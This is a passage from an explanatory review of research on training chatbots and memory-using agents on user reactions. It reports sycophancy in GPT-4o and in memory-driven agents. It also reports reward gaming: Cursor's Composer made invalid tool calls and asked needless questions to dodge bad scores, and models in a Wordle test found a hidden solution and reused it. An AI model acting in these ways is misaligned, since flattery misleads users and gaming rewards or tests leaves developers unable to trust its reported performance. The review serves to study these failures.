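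The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and earlier versions of ChatGPT. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved on all five main benchmarks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has an AI judge compare answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight percentage points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on difficult maths and coding. The other two models improved slightly on most of the tests.

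The conversations came from about 3% of a much larger collection, chosen because users had complained, corrected the model or asked for changes. When trained on 14,000 randomly picked conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval and at following instructions, but by less, and it got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding. This is good evidence that learning from ordinary users doesn't have to ruin a model, even without cleaning up the data.

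These test results are weak evidence about sycophancy, because the tests probably could not have detected it. They measured instruction-following, knowledge, maths, coding, creative writing and the general quality of answers. None was designed to check whether a model gives in when a user insists on something false. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to target vulnerable users passed even tests designed to detect sycophancy, so passing these more general tests is little evidence that a model is not sycophantic.

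The method could also teach sycophancy. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer and the model tends to back down, the model will assign that answer a lower probability after reading the objection, and training will make the answer rarer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up messages could reward misleading answers and that their method can't by itself distinguish good lessons from bad ones. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method amounts to raising the user's own hidden reward. In theory, then, it still trains the model for approval, although it uses much better information than a click.

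The difference in information may matter a great deal in practice. A user pleased by a flattering answer might click thumbs-up, but if they close the window without sending a follow-up, the method has nothing to learn from. Learning mainly from complaints removes one of the easiest ways to reward sycophancy, though it doesn't rule it out.

A model trained this way can also unlearn a preference. In one experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 exchanges, then long, formal ones. The model kept updating its weights throughout and soon switched to the new style. The experiment tested writing style rather than flattery, but it shows that a habit can fade quickly when users start objecting to it and training continues.

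Feedback that only reports what happened removes the danger of a mistaken objection. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models learn from playing two text-based puzzle games, which responded to each move with a description, such as that the player had hit a wall. The models improved over successive rounds without any reward signal. This kind of learning avoids the problem because the feedback doesn't depend on pleasing anyone, but most conversations with a chatbot don't provide feedback of this kind.

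### Limiting each lesson to where it applies

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a fair complaint if it applies the complaint too widely. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting each message into parts and deciding how far each part should apply. In the paper's example, a single user reply corrects a fact, mentions a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. The correction and the length limit are fixes, which any good answer to the original request must satisfy. The analogy is a refinement, which would improve some answers but isn't necessary. The poem request gives the model no information about the original answer.

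Fixes change the model's default behaviour through a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. Refinements train a separate set of added weights, called the specialist. The specialist reads the request and the model's first answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. It suggested changes to fewer than one in five answers on every test.

When Qwen3-8B sorted real users' feedback in this way, it classed 19% of the parts as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as containing nothing to learn. A method that applied every message in full to the model's default behaviour would therefore generalise mostly from feedback that didn't justify doing so.

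Sorting the feedback improved the results. On MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from feedback, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 before training, 49.6 with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 55.9 with the new method. With another model, Ministral3-14B, sending fixes and refinements through the same set of weights lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1, which suggests that the separation itself helps.

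This approach might limit sycophancy. If one user asks for more encouragement, that should count as a refinement and not make the model more encouraging to everybody. But the main benchmarks didn't test this, and the sorting depends on the model's own judgement. A model that accepts a user's false correction as a fix would build the error into its default behaviour. The specialist could also learn to add encouragement only when a request suggests that the user wants it, which is worryingly similar to what happened with the 2% of vulnerable users.

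Li and colleagues also compared feedback from simulated and real users, counting it as fully usable if it was relevant, specific and actionable, and identified a problem. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks and real users on 50%, and the gap hardly narrowed when the kinds of task were matched. The feedback consisted of written comments rather than ratings, but the result gives reason to suspect that models would learn more slowly from real people than they did from the simulated users in the therapy and shopping experiments.

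## Records of deployed systems trained or selected on user reactions

Real users give sparser and vaguer feedback than simulated ones, but it has been enough to change products from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. The companies' accounts are messier than experiments, because each company chose what to publish and some changed several things at once. Anthropic's researchers instead looked at which conversations users of its chatbot, Claude, had rated well, without training a model on the ratings.

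### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

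To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a candid answer's total score across all signals is 0.2 points higher than a flattering one's, and that two changes to the training each reduce that lead by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.05, but both together put the flattering one ahead by 0.1. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, it would flatter users 12% of the time without the changes, 38% with one and 73% with both. A developer who tested the changes separately would find the model still mostly candid.

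OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. User reactions therefore influenced both the model's training and the choice of which version to release.

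The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model despite these doubts because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

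OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

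The public quickly objected to a model that the people in the A/B test had liked. One likely reason is that people in a test see only their own conversations, where the praise may seem deserved. On social media, everyone could see that the chatbot was praising everybody.

Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal review concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its longer public account, OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs signal, a comparison needed to measure how much the ratings contributed. The episode is good evidence that user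 approval helped to make the model sycophantic and got it through testing, but it does not show that the ratings would have done so alone.

The rollback did not remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, but 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o every day when the company announced that it would retire that model in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

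OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Why Meta's chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on these hearts and tested them on the public.

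They chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to keep using the chatbot. When new users gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers on their first day, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot will probably both give it hearts and come back.

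Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely an answer was to receive one. When they checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. A developer can therefore learn what earns a heart even though 99.9% of answers get none, as long as the product has enough users.

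The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three received rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in a safety test | Replies containing "bye" |
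|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million answers. Its margin of error runs from roughly 19% to 37%, and that of the smaller increase from 1% to 19%. The real margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent, while one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

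Han and colleagues give the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness scores come from a reward model, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. By the formula for such models, a fall of 0.25 points means raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. This rough estimate from averages suggests a modest loss.

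The clearest sign that the training went wrong is that the chatbot started saying goodbye in conversations that weren't over. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users who had thanked the chatbot for its help would put a heart on its goodbye, although they were probably grateful for the help that came before it. The reward model learned this link, so training rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye.

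When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Another heart-trained model answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with people coming back, but training on them produced a chatbot that was too quick to end conversations.

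The researchers found all this by reading conversations and counting words, and they acknowledge that the reading doesn't scale. Bad advice in a cheerful tone is much harder to spot than a misplaced goodbye, and the study did not measure sycophancy. There was some reason for concern about it, because the heart-trained models were noticeably more cheerful and gained the most hearts in role play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

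### Meta's later doubts about thumbs-up

In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later report from Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about training on reactions. They describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and they connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.

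They also found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click only on the final answer, so a model trained to predict these clicks scored long answers above clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between activities. A reward model could therefore predict reactions partly by recognising the activity, such as a romantic role play, without assessing the quality of the answer.

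Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used the signals only to help rank candidate answers, and the chatbot then learned from the best ones. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging the answers were.

Even this reward could be misleading. For the twelfth version, a check based on user conversations predicted that the new model's answers would beat the old model's 70.7% of the time, while a check based on internal conversations predicted 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, the new model barely changed how many people used the chatbot, and those who used it engaged 2.9% less. The new model also used far more emojis. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

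The A/B test caught this failure because it reduced engagement, which the test measured. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement per user. A version that kept people talking but harmed their sleep or friendships would probably have passed too.

Nie and colleagues also found that a habit can grow without any direct reward for it. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to imitate earlier messages in a conversation. To stop such a habit, a developer has to clean up the training conversations as well as correct the reward.

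### Cursor's live training

Meta's training relied on users occasionally tapping a heart, whereas Cursor can see what programmers do with the code its model writes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor keeps retraining its coding model, Composer, on this behaviour while people use it.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from people using the current version. It turns their reactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases it. The process takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

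In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The first two measures are closer to what users want than a heart reaction is, since a programmer who keeps an edit has usually found it useful. But a model that gave in whenever a programmer insisted on a bad idea might also get fewer complaints, which would count as an improvement in the test.

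Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands a coding model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. On a task it was likely to fail, Composer could therefore get a bad score for a real attempt but not for an invalid call. Each bad score made a real attempt less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, invalid calls became more probable without being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

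Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. When an edit looked risky, it asked the user for clarification instead. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

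At Meta, training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions, and models trained to predict thumbs-up rated long answers above clarifying questions. At Cursor, training pushed towards more questions. Both results came from details of how each company turned users' behaviour into a number, and probably not from anything users meant to teach about when a question is helpful.

### Do real users expose cheating?

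Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores people's reactions. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users will object if their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a "bug report" for the company.

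There is some truth to this, because a user whose program won't run finds out quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and the company can correct the reward the same day and release a better model. By contrast, the simulated users in the booking experiment could not see the error message and left satisfied.

But Cursor's examples support the argument less well than they might. The company noticed the needless questions when its monitoring figures fell, and it doesn't say that users exposed the broken calls either. Jackson and colleagues also make their argument conditional on the reward truly capturing what users want, which it didn't do in either example.

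The argument is weakest when harm is slow to appear. Suppose Composer makes an edit that works but contains a security flaw. The programmer keeps the edit, which counts as a success. If someone discovers the flaw six months later, Cursor could by then have released more than 800 newer versions, trained on thousands of similar successes. The person harmed might be a customer of the programmer's company who has never used Composer and cannot give feedback on it. There is no evidence that Composer has learned to write insecure code this way, but Cursor could not detect the problem from user reactions within an hour.

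The delay may get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect coding models to work on longer tasks and to hear from users only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer, because people will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. That should help with faults users can see in the finished program, but the security flaw would still be there.

### What Claude's users rated highly

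Sycophantic advice can do harm that the user never notices. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which people risked losing their own judgement to Claude. They distinguish the risks of users coming to believe something false, letting Claude decide what is right or wrong, and leaving personal decisions and actions to it. For example, Claude might say yes when a user asks whether their partner is a narcissist, or write a break-up message that the user then sends.

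The researchers had AI models classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. According to Anthropic, the figures were about one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

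They then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across different subjects. A company that used these ratings directly as a reward would therefore probably make such conversations more common.

When people seemed to have acted on what Claude told them, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average if they had gone against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to a partner or relative and regretted it immediately. But the share stayed above average if they had taken on false beliefs. Some of these people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

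The method partly produces this contrast. The classifier often recognised harmful actions because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. It recognised false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users. The study also compares different conversations, so it cannot show that the same people changed their minds.

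Even so, the result shows a limit of delayed ratings. In the shopping experiment described earlier, customers lowered their ratings after discovering that the television lacked the feature they wanted. Someone who believes a false story about their family may never learn that it is false. Their rating a month later would then be as favourable as the first, and training on it would reward the false story again.

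Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different answer. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Risky conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or their reasons for rating had changed.

Some answers that the study counts as risky may not be bad. In one of its test conversations, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. One answer tells them to stop and eat. Another gives the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The study classes only the first as disempowering, but many people would find it more helpful, so some of the high ratings for risky answers may be deserved.

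That conversation comes from a test of whether a reward model favours such answers as users do. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over people's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selection didn't make risky answers much more common, so the reward model apparently lacked the strong preference for them suggested by the raw ratings. It didn't make them much less common either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI judge that classified the answers was inconsistent.

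### How soon the harm became visible

Cursor could see within hours that Composer was editing less, if it was watching the right figure. Meta needed a week-long test to find that its twelfth social chatbot was less engaging, and found the misplaced goodbyes by examining live trial results. GPT-4o's flattery became a public embarrassment two days after release, though OpenAI's testers had sensed it earlier. In each case, someone could recognise the fault from a few answers or from a figure the company already tracked.

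Harm to people who relied on ChatGPT emerged much more slowly. In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people had gone to hospital and three had died.

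These cases can't be used to measure the effect of training on thumbs-up. At least one of the people who died had begun confiding in ChatGPT before the HH update, and we don't know how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But the cases do show how long serious harm can go unnoticed. Some people were caught up in these conversations for weeks or months, and many came back every day, which had counted in HH's favour in OpenAI's A/B test.

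In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a company cannot treat a user's daily return as evidence that the user is doing well. OpenAI has since begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which can reveal some users who are doing badly even when they still give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

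## Tests of agents that remember what pleased users

Cursor's live training takes about five hours to turn users' reactions into a new model, but an agent that keeps notes can behave differently in its next session without any training. Personal agents are now a mass-market product. According to Fortune, OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. The broadcaster CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half. An agent that handles someone's email for months needs some record of what that person likes. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that memory can make sycophancy worse.

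### From a stored case to a new answer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, set out how an agent can learn from memory alone. After a task, the agent has a record of what it did and some feedback, such as a customer's rating. The software condenses these into a short entry and adds it to a store. When a new request arrives, the software searches the store for similar entries, puts them beside the request and passes everything to the model:

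answer = model(new request + retrieved entries)

The retrieved entries can change the model's answer without changing its weights, because the model calculates its answer from all the text it is given. If the entries describe three customers who got refunds and left five stars, the model is more likely to offer another refund.

Searching by similarity also weakens the protection that averaging gives. Suppose three of the 1,000 past cases in a store are refunds that earned a top rating. Zhao and colleagues' agents read only the three most similar entries, so when a customer mentions a refund, those three could be the only past cases the agent reads.

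Models also seem to rely heavily on whatever the search returns. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured attention, a rough guide to how much a model draws on each piece of text. After they adjusted for length, the retrieved notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also returned notes when none were relevant to the question. On 1,700 questions designed to catch irrelevant, repetitive or sycophantic answers, adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%.

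### Refunds and high ratings

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether memories of pleased users can lead an agent to act unsafely. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a list of past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. They counted an answer as unsafe if it went against the interests of the user or the business by repeating what had earned good feedback. For example, a service agent might offer a refund that nobody had asked for, because refunds had brought high ratings. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

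Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested gave any unsafe answers.

The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the result shows how a model responds to a misleading record but not how often records become misleading. A real record would probably also include refunds that earned poor ratings, or polite refusals that earned good ones. To see whether the problem could develop on its own, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its unsafe answers rose suddenly. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60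 and received a high rating.

This looks similar to the Get Bear Smart Society's claim that a single success may be enough to condition a bear, but the evidence is one model's answers to ten requests, and the explanation comes from reading the logs afterwards. Repeating the simulation without that one refund would have been a much better test.

### The same cases with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the 40 cases to 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Shao also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check. The researchers also tried adding a written warning to the prompt. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers across the 11 models, calculated from their separate scores.

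| Field | No memories | With memories | With memories and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The sales results are hard to interpret because ten of the models gave unsafe answers in 40–80% of cases even without memories. Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe answers without memories, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In customer service, though, ten models went from almost no unsafe answers without memories to 90% or 100% with them. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memories. Each field had only ten cases, so a single answer changes a model's score by ten percentage points, but a jump from 0% to 100% is too large to be due to chance.

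Warning models about their memories did not reliably prevent unsafe answers. In the earlier study, telling models that memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide for themselves reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the re-test, a warning eliminated unsafe answers in sales for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2 still gave an unsafe answer in every customer-service case. For two other models, the rate of unsafe answers in sales rose from 80% to 100%.

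### Memories that agents collected themselves

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of hand-written memories by letting agents collect their own. The agents carried out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home and stored what they learned. When the researchers then gave them harmful requests, all seven models were more likely to comply. On one web-browsing test, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

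A longer prompt can by itself make a model less careful, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, close to where it started, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the rise. The entries described how to get things done but not when to stop. An entry about lighting something in a kitchen is harmless until someone asks the agent to start a fire. Retrieving more entries made the agents less safe, and their behaviour did not recover as they kept working.

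Shao and colleagues had seen a similar decline in a coding agent, whose refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 54% after it stored strategies from ordinary programming tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026), which studies how agents generalise too far from harmless interactions, also notes that the problem can start from an accurate record. The agents in these experiments learned from completing tasks rather than from pleasing anyone, but the results show that stored memories can lead to bad behaviour that nobody rewarded.

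Some agents also repeat a trick once they have found it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept their memory between games. The researchers had hidden the solution where a model could find it. Three of the five models found and used it, often only after several games, and a model that had done so once almost always did it again. Memory probably helped, since the model no longer had to search, but a model willing to cheat in one game would probably have been willing to cheat in the next even without memory.

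### When an opinion becomes a note

Personal agents also store what their users tell them. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user states a doubtful opinion and the agent writes it down. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent notes that the user prefers this method. In a new chat, the user asks for a guide to help clients tidy a cluttered room, without mentioning the method. The agent tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

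Each task had a first chat of five turns and a second chat of three questions. The agent could carry information from the first to the second only through notes it had chosen to write. The researchers tested 16 models in two popular open-source agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Another AI model judged whether the agent, in its later answers, sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The failure rate, which is the average of these four measures, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

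Mao and colleagues did not randomize which claims the agents saved. A model that readily saves a claim might have agreed with it anyway. The gap was still 28.4 percentage points among runs of the same task and 25.3 points among runs with the same model and program, so differences between tasks or models explain only part of it. The user's wording could account for some of the rest, since Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that users presented as a signed note to keep but only 23% of those they presented as a passing opinion.

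The agents often changed a claim as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled preference or a fact. In 25%, the note omitted the claim's source, so an agent reading it in a later session cannot tell that the "fact" was a user's passing remark. Saved claims also affected second chats about other subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

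Newer models did much better. The failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol in Hermes-Agent, and from 53.5% to 12.7% in OpenClaw. The newest models from four companies resisted doubtful claims more often and saved fewer of them, but the notes they did write still did harm. Across these models, the failure rate was 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8% when it had not.

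This study examined claims, and nobody rated the agent, so it does not show that approval conditions an agent. Some of the failures may also be what the user wanted, since a person who explains a working method five times may expect the agent to use it. The benchmark is better evidence that a single instance of agreement can persist after the conversation ends.

### What a summary of the user leaves out

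An agent can be more sycophantic when it relies on notes than when it rereads the whole conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or notes from a commercial memory system. They counted how often the model switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the one the user's mistake implied.

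GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7% of moral questions when given the full conversation, and on 41.2% when given notes from a memory system called Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the rates were only 1.1% and 3.5%. The increase seems to come mainly from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. Mem0 mostly kept what the user had said and lost the assistant's objections, so it made little difference whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or criticised it. Another system, Zep, kept more of the assistant's side, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 18.1% of moral questions when given Zep's notes.

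Notes had the opposite effect when the user in the stored conversation had been right. Models given such notes from Mem0 corrected about 87% of the moral answers they had first got wrong. The same mechanism therefore makes an agent better informed or more sycophantic, depending on whether the user was right.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied real users, whereas Bensal and colleagues invented theirs. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then had a model condense each student's conversations into a profile. They asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

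Adding a profile raised the rate of such answers by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The students' full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. This fits the finding that condensing a conversation does more harm than keeping it, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have had a larger effect than the profiles themselves. Even long conversations unrelated to the student made some models more agreeable, by 9 points in Gemini's case.

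### Correcting the note or correcting the agent

Mao and colleagues tried four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, three of them after the first chat. The table shows the failure rate when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
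| Agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The reductions look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to correct. Editing the note brought the failure rate down to about the level of runs without a saved claim. Yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, perhaps because the agent often wrote a correction beside the claim instead of deleting it.

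The fourth remedy was to stop the agent from saving the claim. A mild warning had little effect, but a strong instruction reduced the failure rate across all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. These rates are slightly below those of runs without a saved claim, even though the agents still saved about 14% of the claims. The instruction must therefore have done more than prevent saving, and the notes the agents still wrote were indeed less likely to overstate the claim.

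In Bensal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, taking a claim back in conversation worked well. When the user accepted the assistant's correction, the average rate of switching on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The results probably differ because Bensal and colleagues' users changed their minds before the system had written its notes, whereas Mao and colleagues' users did so after the agent had stored the claim.

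Better note-taking also helped. Bensal and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 41.0% of moral questions when it used Mem0's usual notes. Adding a warning that notes might contain misconceptions reduced this to 26.5%. Including the assistant's replies when extracting notes reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with prose summaries of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%. The last two changes also slightly improved the model's recall of ordinary facts. But the summaries could not reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a history grew.

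Making a personal agent cautious about all its memories makes it less helpful, because most of what it remembers is useful. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with good evidence, but it made the model 13–21% worse at tasks that called for personal advice. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse still, lowering scores in most tests.

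Adding a newer note may not be enough either. In the same study, after users changed a preference, a memory system called A-Mem retrieved both the old note and the new one in almost every case, but a small model, Qwen3-8B, still answered correctly only 24% of the time. This is a little like extinction in animals, which leaves the old lesson in place beside the new one. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered correctly 73% of the time with the same memory system, so the old note doesn't always prevent a correct answer.

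### Why the models disagree

A model that is unaffected by one kind of memory may be affected by another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in the refund re-test, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, switched to the user's mistaken view on 40.2% of Bensal and colleagues' moral questions when it had notes from Mem0. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the students' profiles, whereas GPT-5.2 did badly on both the refund cases and the moral questions. These comparisons are between different model versions, but the notes also differed. A student's profile gives a general description of a person, while the notes on moral questions contained an opinion that pointed to a particular answer.

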